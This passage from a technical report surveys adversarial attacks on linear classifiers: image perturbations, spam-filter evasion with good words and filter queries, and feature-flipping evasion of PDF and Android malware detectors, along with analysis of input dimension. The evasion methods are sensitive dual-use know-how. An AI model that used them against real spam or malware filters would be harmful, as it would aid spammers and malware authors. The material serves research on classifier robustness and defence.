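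Pushing along the target's weights alone has a more basic weakness. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the scores equally, so it changes no decisions, but it can turn the target's weights in any direction. Adding (2, 0) to each weight vector in the three-class example makes C's weights (1, 0) and A's weights (3, 0). A push along C's weights then raises A's score more than C's, and C never wins. The other two directions stay the same because they depend only on differences between weight vectors.

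Softmax training usually prevents this. Each update to the weights sums to zero across the classes, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks any sum they started with. The equally weighted average of all the classes' weight vectors is therefore close to zero, so subtracting it from the target's weights barely changes them.

### A linear classifier on ImageNet

In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, Karpathy used this simplest direction on a large model. He shrank the 1.2 million ImageNet training images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a softmax classifier directly on the pixel values. With three colour values per pixel, each image is a list of 12,288 numbers, so a classifier for 1,000 classes has 12.3 million weights. Training took a few tens of minutes on one graphics card.

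The best version of the classifier ranked the correct class first for 3.0% of images and among its top five for about 10%, compared with 0.1% and 0.5% for random guessing. To make the classifier label an image as a goldfish, Karpathy added a fraction of the goldfish weights to the image. The same method worked for other classes and for images of random noise, and he reported that the changes could be imperceptible.

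An untargeted attack tells us little about a classifier that is wrong on 97% of images, since it already misclassifies most of them without an attack. The targeted result is more informative, because the classifier would seldom choose goldfish by accident. But Karpathy shows only a few pictures and gives neither a success rate nor the size of the changes, so it's hard to compare this classifier with others.

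He also compared three strengths of regularisation, here a penalty on the squared weights, also called weight decay. The most heavily regularised model had smooth weight patterns and 1.6% accuracy, and fooling it required visible changes to the images. The model with 3.0% accuracy had noisier weights. A third model, with very little regularisation, reached 2.8% accuracy. Its altered images looked almost identical to the originals, and it misclassified them with 100% confidence.

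Karpathy suggests that regularisation makes the weights smaller, so the image has to change more to move a score by a given amount. That explains why the attacker needs a larger change to reach high confidence, but not why the boundary would be farther away, since scaling all the weights and constants together leaves it in place. Regularisation can move the boundary farther away only by changing the weights relative to one another, and the smoother patterns show that it did. A likely reason this helps is that noise in the weights increases the norm of the differences between the classes' weights, which lets a given change to the image remove more of the correct class's lead, but adds little to the lead itself.

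Szegedy and colleagues had already measured the effect on MNIST, using linear softmax classifiers for all ten digits and pixel values from 0 to 1. They looked for the smallest change that made the classifier mislabel each training image, and reported the root-mean-square change per pixel. Multiplying this by 28, the square root of the number of pixels (784), gives the L2 norm.

| Weight decay | Test error | Average change per pixel | Average L2 norm |
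|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |

Going from the weakest to the middle weight decay setting made the necessary change about 60% larger and added two percentage points to the test error. The next step made the change another 40% larger and added more than ten points to the error. Even with the strongest weight decay, every training image remained open to attack. These distances come from the approximate method that overshot in the three-class example, so the true distances may be somewhat smaller.

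### Ten digits, and why the gradient can mislead

Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a linear softmax classifier on all ten MNIST digits, using the untargeted fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.25, as in their experiment with 3s and 7s, the error rate was 99.9%, and the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was 79.3%. The attack only pushes the image away from the correct digit, so we can't tell from this result how often an attack with the same ε could produce a digit of the attacker's choice.

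The method is exact with two classes but not with ten. With ten, the loss combines several score differences, and its gradient at the original image may point towards a class that is out of reach within the perturbation budget. As Goodfellow and colleagues remark in another context, one perturbation usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all the classes. This hardly matters for their digits, because a perfect attack could raise the error by at most 0.1 percentage points. On a classifier that looks more robust, the method could miss many successful attacks.

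In the one-feature classifier, the loss for A at x = 0 increases with x, because B is more probable than C. With a budget of 0.9, the gradient attack therefore moves to x = 0.9, where B scores 0.9 and A still has the highest score, 1. Moving to x = −0.9 would have raised C's score to 1.2.

Smaller steps do not solve the problem. An attack that climbs the loss from a random starting point within the budget ends up on the left only if it starts below −0.10, which happens 44% of the time. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) measured how often such attacks succeed on a million random linear classifiers. With three classes and two random starts, repeated gradient steps found a wrong answer in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, this fell to 92.39%.

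To fix this, they attack each score difference separately. For a linear classifier, each attack is a two-class problem with an exact solution, so trying every other class always finds a misclassification if one exists within the allowed perturbation. With ten digits, this takes nine attacks per image.

A targeted attack on a linear classifier avoids this difficulty. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, write both attacks with one expression, the score of a given class minus the highest score among the others. The untargeted attacker minimizes it for the correct class, and the search can get stuck in a valley that is not the deepest. The targeted attacker instead maximizes it for the target class. For a linear classifier the expression is concave, so it has no separate lower peaks, and sufficiently small uphill steps lead to the best point within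 the budget. In the one-feature example, an attacker who aims for C moves left from every starting point.

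## How were linear spam and malware filters evaded before deep learning?

A spam filter has only two classes, and the spammer always wants the label "legitimate". Unlike someone attacking an image classifier, a spammer doesn't mind if people notice the changes, as long as the message still sells the product and the changes take little effort. Security researchers were studying this problem by 2004, and most of the filters they attacked were linear.

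### Why a naive Bayes filter is linear

Naive Bayes was the usual spam filter of the early 2000s. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email, and treats the words as independent of one another within each class. The probability of a message is then a product with one factor for each word in the vocabulary, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

score = ln(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ ln(P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate))

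Here xᵢ is 1 if the message contains word i and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the word "meeting" occurs in 4% of spam and 16% of legitimate messages. If the word is present, it contributes ln(0.04/0.16) = −1.39 to the score. If it is absent, it contributes ln(0.96/0.84) = 0.13. Adding the word therefore lowers the score by 1.52, whatever other words the message contains, so its weight is −1.52 and the 0.13 goes into the constant. The filter is linear because it scores words as if they were independent, although real words are not.

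### Choosing which words to add

Suppose a message scores +4.0, the filter blocks every message that scores above zero, and the spammer can add four words with weights of −1.5, −1.2, −0.9 and −0.6. The first three lower the score to 0.4 and the fourth lowers it to −0.2, so the spammer needs all four. The margin formula for the L1 norm gives a smaller minimum change, 4.0/1.5 = 2.67, because it puts the whole change on the first word. But a yes-or-no feature can change only once, so the spammer must also use words with smaller weights.

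Adding the words with the most negative weights first gets the message through with the fewest added words. The choice is harder when the spammer wants to minimize something that varies between words, such as their length. Suppose the message scores only +2.0 and the same four words add 6, 5, 3 and 4 characters. If the spammer starts with the words that lower the score most per character, they add the third word and then the first, which gets the message through with 9 added characters. Adding the second and third words instead takes only 8.

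This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves packing items of different sizes and values into limited space. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that it is NP-hard. They approximated the optimal solution to any desired precision by rounding the weights and building the solution one feature at a time.

### A game between filter and spammer

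Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which each side has gains and losses. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost one unit for each added word, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. In a second version, the loss depended on the number of characters added, and in a third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. The test data were 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The table gives the number of spam messages that got through when the filter lost ten times as much for blocking a legitimate message as for missing a spam message.

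| Spammer's changes | Missed by standard filter | Missed by adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| Up to 200 added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Up to 20 synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When a message looks legitimate, the adapted filter identifies which spam messages the spammer would have turned into it, and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. When spammers added words, this restored detection to about its original level without blocking any legitimate messages.

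The result depends on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, the spammer knows the original filter exactly, and the spammer doesn't know that the filter has changed. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides play repeatedly, with the spammer learning a new naive Bayes model of the filter in each round. The game never settled, because words that the spammer used heavily in one round became common in spam, so the next filter no longer counted them as evidence of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped them, which made them useful again a round later.

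### Good words

Real spammers seldom know a filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer without this knowledge would need to get the median blocked spam message past the filter. They trained naive Bayes and logistic regression filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, using nearly 290,000 features, and set both to block 10% of legitimate email. They note that some of this 10% reflects mistakes in the users' labels.

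| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words, best list | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in English but rare in spam, best list | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by queries | 59 | 20 |
| Best words found by queries | 29 | 9 |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cited the study as evidence that random or common words do not work against naive Bayes. But a spammer who compared ordinary English text with a public spam archive needed only 112 words and did not have to send the filter any test messages.

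Querying the filter reduced the number of words needed much further. The spammer finds two messages that differ by one word, where the filter blocks one and passes the other, and then tests which other words get the blocked one through. Finding the first good words took about 3,000 to 4,000 queries, and finding the best ones took 62,000 to 69,000.

Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody attacked it, but it was easier to evade when the spammer could query the filter. When both filters were rescaled so that adding words with a total weight of −1 got the median blocked message through, the most negative word weight was −0.63 for logistic regression and −0.13 for naive Bayes. A single word could therefore supply almost two thirds of the weight needed to get that message past logistic regression. Stronger regularisation raised the number of words needed by 60% to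 100%, but logistic regression was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. Without queries, logistic regression was harder to evade if the spammer had the best word list for each filter. One likely reason is that choosing words by comparing their frequencies is close to how naive Bayes computes its weights.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, frequent retraining. Word lists found by queries cut blocked spam by between 63% and more than 99%. After retraining on altered spam, all the filters blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as before the attack. Lowd and Meek assumed that the filter's owner could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

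### How many queries are enough?

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a nearly optimal evasion when the attacker sees only the filter's decisions. They called an attack efficient if the number of queries grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

With continuous features, the attacker can adjust one feature until the input is almost on the boundary, then measure how much each other feature must change to cross it. These measurements reveal the relative weights to any desired precision. If the cost is proportional to the total change, the minimum-cost evasion alters only the feature with the largest absolute weight per unit of cost. The attacker can therefore find an evasion whose cost is within any chosen percentage of the minimum.

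Yes-or-no features do not allow such fine adjustments. Even deciding whether a given word can change the filter's answer is NP-complete, so the attacker cannot expect to recover all the weights. But if all changes count equally, an efficient method still finds an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts with all the changes that would turn the attacker's spam message into a particular legitimate message. It then drops any change that isn't needed and replaces any two changes with one wherever the result still gets through the filter.

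To see why this works, suppose the score has to fall by 4 and two changes are enough. At least one of the two must lower the score by 2 or more. Now suppose the method has reached a list of five other changes, none of which it can drop. Any four of them lower the score by less than 4 in total, so some pair of those four lowers it by less than 2. Replacing that pair with the change that lowers it by at least 2 leaves a shorter list that still works, so the method cannot have finished.

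Lowd and Meek tested the method on filters trained on the Hotmail data, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median evasion took 23 changes for naive Bayes and 10 for logistic regression. Evasions typically exceeded the minimum by 14% for naive Bayes and 17% for logistic regression, and by at most 50%, well below the guaranteed limit of 100%. The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for logistic regression. Restricting the method to the 1,000 most common words reduced these medians to 25,000 and 10,000 but required a few more changes. These figures leave out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of logistic regression runs in which the method never found a starting point.

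### Following the gradient

These methods depend on the filter being linear. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) gave a method for any classifier with a differentiable score. The attacker takes small steps against the gradient of the score until the total change reaches a fixed budget. Biggio and colleagues attacked linear classifiers and also support vector machines with an RBF kernel. These support vector machines score an input by its similarity to certain training examples, so the boundary can curve and the gradient varies with the input.

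Following the gradient can lead the attack into regions with little training data, where the score is unreliable. To avoid this, Biggio and colleagues added an optional "mimicry" term that pulls the input towards known legitimate examples.

Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a linear SVM trained on 100 images to separate MNIST 3s from 7s. They limited the total change to an L1 distance of 5,000 grey levels, or about 6 of the 255 levels per pixel on average. Without mimicry, the altered 3 hardly resembled a 7, yet the SVM classified it as one. With mimicry, it looked like a mixture of the two digits. They gave no success rate for digits.

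Their larger experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. Each feature counted how often a certain structural keyword occurred in the file. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only increase the counts. With the detector set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM, however strongly it was regularised. The attack kept raising the same feature, the one whose weight helped the attacker most, as the L1 formula predicts. An attacker who instead used a substitute trained on 100 files labelled by the detector did only slightly worse.

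The RBF SVM was harder to evade than the linear SVM, and a neural network seemed much more robust because its score was almost flat far from the boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack stopped after a few steps. Adding mimicry gave the attack a direction to follow, and it then evaded the network far more often. Against the linear SVM, mimicry reduced the success rate because the plain gradient already pointed in the best direction.

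According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, more people were coming to think at the time that nonlinear classifiers might resist evasion better than linear ones. Šrndić and Laskov had proposed a nonlinear PDF detector in 2013 that withstood their own test, but they later used the gradient attack to show that such detectors were vulnerable too.

### Spreading the weight in an Android malware detector

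Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, attacked Drebin, the linear SVM for Android apps. They use "targeted" differently from this report, to mean an attack that has to get one particular malicious sample through. They used 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones, and kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million yes-or-no features. The attacker could add any feature but remove only those found in the app's code, since removing a permission, for example, would stop part of the app from working.

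An attacker who knows all the weights goes through the features from the largest absolute weight down and flips each one that is allowed to change and lowers the score when flipped. Demontis and colleagues found that changing two features was enough to reduce the share of malware caught to 60%, with the detector set to flag 1% of harmless apps.

By contrast, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code without targeting any detector never brought detection below 90% on a separate malware collection. The tool changes far more of the app, but it doesn't use the classifier's weights to choose the changes.

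The defence follows from the duality of norms. When an attacker can make only a limited number of yes-or-no changes, the largest weights determine how far each change can move the score. Demontis and colleagues therefore trained the SVM with upper and lower limits on every weight, which forces it to use many features. In the spam example, spreading the total weight of −4.2 evenly over ten words would give each a weight of −0.42, and the spammer would have to add all ten words instead of four.

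With these limits, detection fell to 60% only after 15 changes. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, although an increase from 2 changes to 15 is a factor of 7.5. The largest absolute weight fell from about 2.5 to 0.5. That drop alone would be weak evidence because the scale of the weights is arbitrary, but the detection rates do not depend on that scale. An older heuristic, which averages 50 SVMs trained on random halves of the features, spread the weights less evenly and gave less protection.

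Without an attack, the SVM with limited weights detected slightly less malware than the ordinary one. Demontis and colleagues plot this loss but don't give a figure. The averaged SVMs detected the most malware, at over 96%. The protected model also has to use many features, some of them redundant, so it lacks the short list of important features that makes a sparse linear classifier efficient and easy to explain.

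Whatever weights the defence uses, enough changes can give a malicious app nearly the same features as a harmless one, and then no classifier that uses those features can tell them apart. Demontis and colleagues attribute this limit to the features and argue for ones that are harder to manipulate. Their experiments altered lists of features, and they argue that making many such changes to a working app would be difficult.

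### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later attacks have altered the apps themselves. *More Is Never Less* (2026) reports that the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which only adds material to an app, produced an evasive version of every malware sample in all four configurations they studied. It also notes that linear, tree-based and neural detectors still use Drebin's yes-or-no features. An attacker can therefore add the same features even when a more complex classifier replaces the linear one.

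*Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations* (Irawan and Atmajaya, 2026) tested two linear detectors and a combination of both on about 100,000 apps. An attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.10 reduced the F1 score by 68% to 84%. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Training with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme examples, gave modest gains at moderate budgets.

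These figures are hard to translate into risk. A yes-or-no feature cannot change by 0.10, so altering one by that amount produces an input that does not correspond to any app. Irawan and Atmajaya also found that an attack with repeated gradient steps consistently did better than FGSM. For a single two-class linear classifier, FGSM should be the best attack under an L-infinity budget, unless the gradient vanishes. If the two detectors are combined nonlinearly, that might explain part of the difference, but it would not explain a difference on each detector separately.

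*DeepTrust* (2025) calls Drebin the most popular framework for detecting Android malware. In April 2025, ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* had separate tracks for attacks on features, attacks on actual apps, and changes in the data over time. The last track matters because, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), most tests of malware detectors against attack assume that the data stay the same. The Drebin experiment made the same assumption, since it split its apps into training and test sets at random rather than by date. Its figure of 15 changes therefore measures protection on apps like those in the training data, and protection against next year's malware could be better or worse.

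## Does a large number of input features cause the weakness?

The best-known explanation for why small changes defeat linear classifiers is that their inputs have so many features. Goodfellow and colleagues make this argument with a short calculation. If a classifier has n features and the average absolute value of its weights is m, the L1 norm of the weights is mn, so an attack with an L-infinity budget of ε can change the score by εmn. If m stays the same as n grows, the change in the score grows in proportion to n, while the largest change to any single feature stays at ε.

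For example, if m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255 (a single brightness step), the attack moves the score by 0.03 on a 784-pixel digit, by 0.48 on a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, and by 118 on a colour photograph with a million pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to steganography, or hiding a message in a picture. The classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even when the picture contains much stronger patterns that don't match them.

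The calculation gives how much the score moves, but whether the decision flips also depends on the score's original distance from the decision threshold. Goodfellow and colleagues don't work out how that distance changes with n.

### Why random noise does so much less

Suppose each feature moves up or down by ε according to its own coin toss. Most of the changes cancel, so the score changes by zero on average, with a standard deviation of ε times the L2 norm of the weights. If every weight has the absolute value m, the standard deviation is εm√n, compared with a change of εmn for the attack. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, the attack would then move the score 28 times as far as noise typically does.

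The same factor appears when the attack and the random noise have the same L2 length r. The attack changes the score by r‖w‖₂. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that the first one points along w, only the first coordinate of the noise affects the score. The squares of all d coordinates add up to r², and because the noise's direction is random, each square averages r²/d. The typical change in the score is therefore r‖w‖₂/√d, so noise has to be √d times as long as the attack to have the same effect.

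Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a version of this for noise that is allowed to flip the decision only a small share of the time. If that share is 1% and there are 784 features, their bounds put the factor between 8.6 and 19. It is lower than 28 because about 1% of noise vectors push the score towards the boundary by at least 2.33 times the typical amount, so the factor should be about 28/2.33 = 12.

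Their experiment is consistent with this. They trained a linear SVM to tell MNIST 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to an L2 length of 1. On average, an attack of length 0.08 flipped the decision, while the classifier withstood noise of length 0.97, 12 times as long as the attack and almost as long as the image. The nearest image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average.

For norms other than L2, the factor depends on the weights. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, show that for L-infinity it is proportional to the L1 norm of the weights divided by their L2 norm. For 784 features, this ratio is 28 if all the weights have the same absolute size, about 22 for typical random weights, and 1 if the classifier uses only one feature, since noise in other features can't cancel the noise in that one. For L1 and random weights,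 the corresponding ratio is larger, roughly 100, because the attacker can put the whole perturbation on the feature with the largest weight, which random noise rarely does.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar contrast for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. When the features are normally distributed, the extra error from having to withstand most random perturbations disappears as the number of features grows, but the extra error from having to withstand the worst perturbation does not.

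Cancellation also makes random noise a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a neural network on MNIST images after randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel. The network still misclassified 86.2% of examples made with the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise.

### Enlarging the digits

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score w·x also grows with n. If an image gains pixels but the typical pixel values and weights stay the same, the score and the attack's effect both grow in proportion to n. Their ratio stays the same, so the extra pixels don't help the attacker.

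To test this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation, which fills in new pixels from the values of their neighbours. They added a little random noise to both sets of images and trained a linear SVM on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took changes with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing these norms by 28 and 200 gives a root-mean-square change of 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the attack was no less visible on the large images, even though they had 51 times as many pixels.

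The margin formula explains the result. Suppose we replace each pixel with k identical copies and divide its weight equally among them. The score and the L1 norm of the weights stay the same, so the L-infinity margin does too. In Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation, n rises by a factor of k and m falls by the same factor, so εmn doesn't change. The L2 norm of the weights falls by a factor of √k, so the L2 margin rises by a factor of √k, but so does the L2 length of the image.

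An SVM divides weight equally among identical pixels because this minimizes its penalty on squared weights. If a linear classifier instead starts with random weights and learns by gradient descent without a penalty, identical pixels receive identical updates, so the initial random differences between their weights never disappear. These differences cancel on clean images, but an attacker can exploit them by changing the pixels separately.

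Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) calculated the effect of such random weights in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. The usual initial weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which keeps the typical size of the score constant. The attack's effect εmn therefore grows with √n, not with n as Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the calculation to deep networks with random weights. In their experiments, the dependence on image size remained after training, but strong regularisation eventually removed it.

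Tanay and Griffin concluded that high dimension does not explain adversarial examples, and proposed instead that they arise when the decision boundary tilts too close to the data. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a regularised linear classifier becomes no more vulnerable when the extra pixels only repeat information in the others. It did not test pixels that add new information.

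### Many weak features

Extra features can matter a lot if each adds independent evidence. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. A guess from a single feature is right only 51.2% of the time.

If every feature has a weight of 1 and the constant is zero, the average score is 300 for one class and −300 for the other, because the small differences between the means add up. The random variation partly cancels, so the score's standard deviation is only 100. Each class's average score is three standard deviations from the boundary, so the classifier is right 99.9% of the time.

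An attacker who shifts each feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction moves the average score from 300 to −300. Accuracy falls to 0.1%, although the shift is only 6% of each feature's standard deviation. If the attacker chose the direction of each shift at random, accuracy would stay at 99.9%.

The same accuracy is possible with fewer and stronger features, or with more and weaker ones:

| Independent features | Class means | Accuracy of one feature | Accuracy of all together | Shift per feature that cuts accuracy to 0.1% |
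|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 6 |
| 100 | ±0.3 | 61.8% | 99.9% | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | ±0.03 | 51.2% | 99.9% | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.003 | 50.1% | 99.9% | 0.006 |

The shift gets smaller down the table because the features get weaker. If the means stayed at ±0.03 while the number of features rose to a million, an attacker would still have to shift each feature by more than 0.03 to move the average input across the boundary. A large number of features makes the classifier vulnerable only by letting it be accurate while relying on weak features.

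The result is similar in the L2 norm. In every row, the class means are 6 apart and the average input is 3 from the boundary, but the typical length of an input grows from about 3 to about 1,000. Fawzi and colleagues prove that, for two equally common classes and a classifier with no constant, the average L2 margin cannot exceed half the distance between the class means by more than a term proportional to the error rate. If the means are close together, therefore, no choice of weights can give a linear classifier both high accuracy and a large average margin.

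Copied features behave differently from independent ones. Suppose the 10,000 features were really 100 independent ones with means of ±0.03, each repeated 100 times. The copies repeat the random variation along with the evidence, so the variation doesn't cancel across copies, and accuracy is only 61.8%. To reach 99.9%, the 100 original features would need means of ±0.3, and the attacker would then need a shift of 0.6. The enlarged digits resemble this case because their 40,000 pixels were interpolated from 784. Tanay and Griffin did add separate noise to each new pixel, but that noise contains no information about the digit.

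The scale of the features can make dimension look more harmful than it is. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) gives an example in which a model predicts a number from n features. Each feature is the sum of that number and independent noise, with the sum divided by √n. As n grows, the average squared error falls to zero, but the damage from an L-infinity attack of fixed size grows without limit. With 10,000 features, shifting each by 0.01 moves the prediction by 1, which is one standard deviation of the number being predicted. However, a typical feature is only about 0.014 in size, so a shift of 0.01 is large relative to it. A shift equal to a fixed fraction of the typical feature would do the same damage for any n.

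The effect of adding features depends on the norm that limits the attack. Ribeiro and Schön also simulated models with more features than training examples. Adding features made these models more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks but less vulnerable to L2 attacks, because the L2 norm of the fitted weights fell and the L1 norm did not. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) studies models that fit the training data using the weights with the smallest L2 norm, and derives an upper bound on L-infinity damage that grows with the square root of the number of features. It also gives a case where extra features make the model more robust.

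Extra features also cause a problem when classifiers are trained to resist attacks. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) trained linear classifiers this way on a small number of MNIST images. The gap between training and test error under attack was larger when there were more features, and an L1 penalty on the weights reduced it.

### What high-dimensional geometry can prove

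Several researchers have looked for the cause in the geometry of the input space rather than in the classifier. They use concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional shapes, almost every point is close to any region that fills at least half of the shape.

If points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere with radius 1, a flat boundary through the centre divides them in half. In n dimensions, a typical point is only about 1/√n from this boundary, because the squares of its n coordinates add up to 1. With 1,000 dimensions, nearly every point is within 0.1 of the boundary. A curved boundary would not help, because of all regions that cover half the sphere, a half sphere has the fewest points close to its boundary. If each class has half the surface, a linear classifier is therefore as robust on these data as any classifier can be.

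Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a guarantee for every possible classifier. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere, and let V be the highest density of that class's examples, relative to an even spread over the whole surface. A random example from the class is either already misclassified or within a distance ε of another class's region with a probability of at least

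1 − 0.63 · V · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

If the class fills half the sphere evenly, V is 2. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers at least 24% of the examples in 100 dimensions and 99% in 1,000.

For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the inputs fill a cube. Here U is the highest density of the class's images, which is 1 if they are spread evenly over the cube. The probability for an L2 budget of ε is at least

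1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this version of the theorem, which corrects a typo in the original. The number of features does not appear in the theorem, but an L2 change of fixed length is fainter when it is spread over more pixels. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the guarantee covers 99% of images. In a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, a change of that size averages about two brightness steps out of 255. The theorem guarantees much less for L-infinity attacks on the cube, and usually nothing when the changes are small.

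Real images are far from evenly spread. Suppose all the images of one class fit into a box that covers 90% of the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The box has a volume of 0.9^3072, or about e^(−324), so U is at least e^324. The guarantee then provides no information unless ε is at least about 10, an average change of 0.18 per value, which is easy to see. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make the same objection more generally. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, and more so at higher resolution, so they look for the cause of the weakness in the classifiers rather than the images.

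Shafahi and colleagues argue that the number of input features is not the main cause of the weakness. They prove that replacing each MNIST pixel with a b by b block of copies leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if the L2 budget also grows by a factor of b. Yet neural networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, unlike Tanay and Griffin's linear SVM. After adversarial training, doubling the image width doubled the L2 change that the networks withstood, which matches the theorem's result for the best possible classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the ordinary training process.

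Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged MNIST images with CIFAR-10 images. Both sets had ten classes and nearly the same number of values per image, 3,136 and 3,072, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool. They attribute much of this difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which are less concentrated than the digits.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) starts instead from the classifier's mistakes. Its two classes are spheres, one inside the other, which no linear classifier can separate. Neural networks that classified nearly every random point correctly still misclassified other points close to most of them. The paper proves an upper limit on the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake, given how often the classifier errs.

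### The same pictures at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of dimension using real photographs and AI-generated pictures. They used three sets of pictures, one of vegetable seeds, one of food and one from ten image generators, and shrank each set to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. The larger versions contain detail that the smaller ones lack, unlike digits enlarged by interpolation. They trained 192 neural networks, one for each combination of three picture sets, four resolutions, four network designs and four kinds of training or defence.

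They first checked whether the geometric guarantees apply. They estimated the volume of a box containing all the pictures of a class and found that it shrank at least exponentially with the number of values. At 32 by 32 pixels, the average box for the seed pictures had a volume of about e^(−0.8n). The small volume implies a high density, at which the guarantee becomes informative only when the average change per value reaches about 0.5. The attacks typically changed values by 0.001 to 0.01. The volume estimates are rough, because most of the pictures used were altered copies of a few hundred originals, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

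Attacks still became easier as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the average squared change per value needed to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Between widths of 64 and 400, this fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and over 20 for the image generators. These figures use the most robust network at each resolution, which was not always the same one, and this exaggerates some of the drops. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common image network, the factor was 5.6 for both food and seeds.

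The larger pictures have 39 times as many values. If the extra values acted like the copies in the linear examples, the squared change per value would stay the same. If they acted like the weak features in the table, the L2 margin would stay the same, so the squared change per value would fall by a factor of 39. The measured drops lie between these two cases. The comparison is loose because the networks are not linear, but it is consistent with higher resolution adding some new evidence and a lot of repetition.

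The number of values the network processes cannot be the whole explanation. One of the four designs first resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so it always processes the same number of values. Without any defence, the squared change needed to fool it on food pictures still fell by a factor of 6.5. This may be partly because an attacker who can alter a larger original has more pixels to adjust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from geometry, from the pictures and from the networks.

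They also prove that if every class's region fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, reaching a chosen wrong class adds at most about √(ln(1/V₀)/π) to the L2 distance in the guarantee. For 1,000 classes with equal shares, that is about 1.5, however many features there are. The cube's diagonal grows with √n, so the extra distance becomes negligible by comparison. But this theorem assumes the same limit on density as the untargeted one, and their measurements show that real pictures exceed that limit. It also doesn't cover the unreachable classes that some linear classifiers have, since those have no region.

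The table shows the L2 size of the change that targeted attacks needed to succeed on 90% of pictures, divided by the size that untargeted attacks needed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report these ratios for squared sizes, so the values here are the square roots of theirs.

| Pictures | Average target, width 64 | Average target, width 400 | Hardest target, width 64 | Hardest target, width 400 |
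|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 1.95 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.77 |
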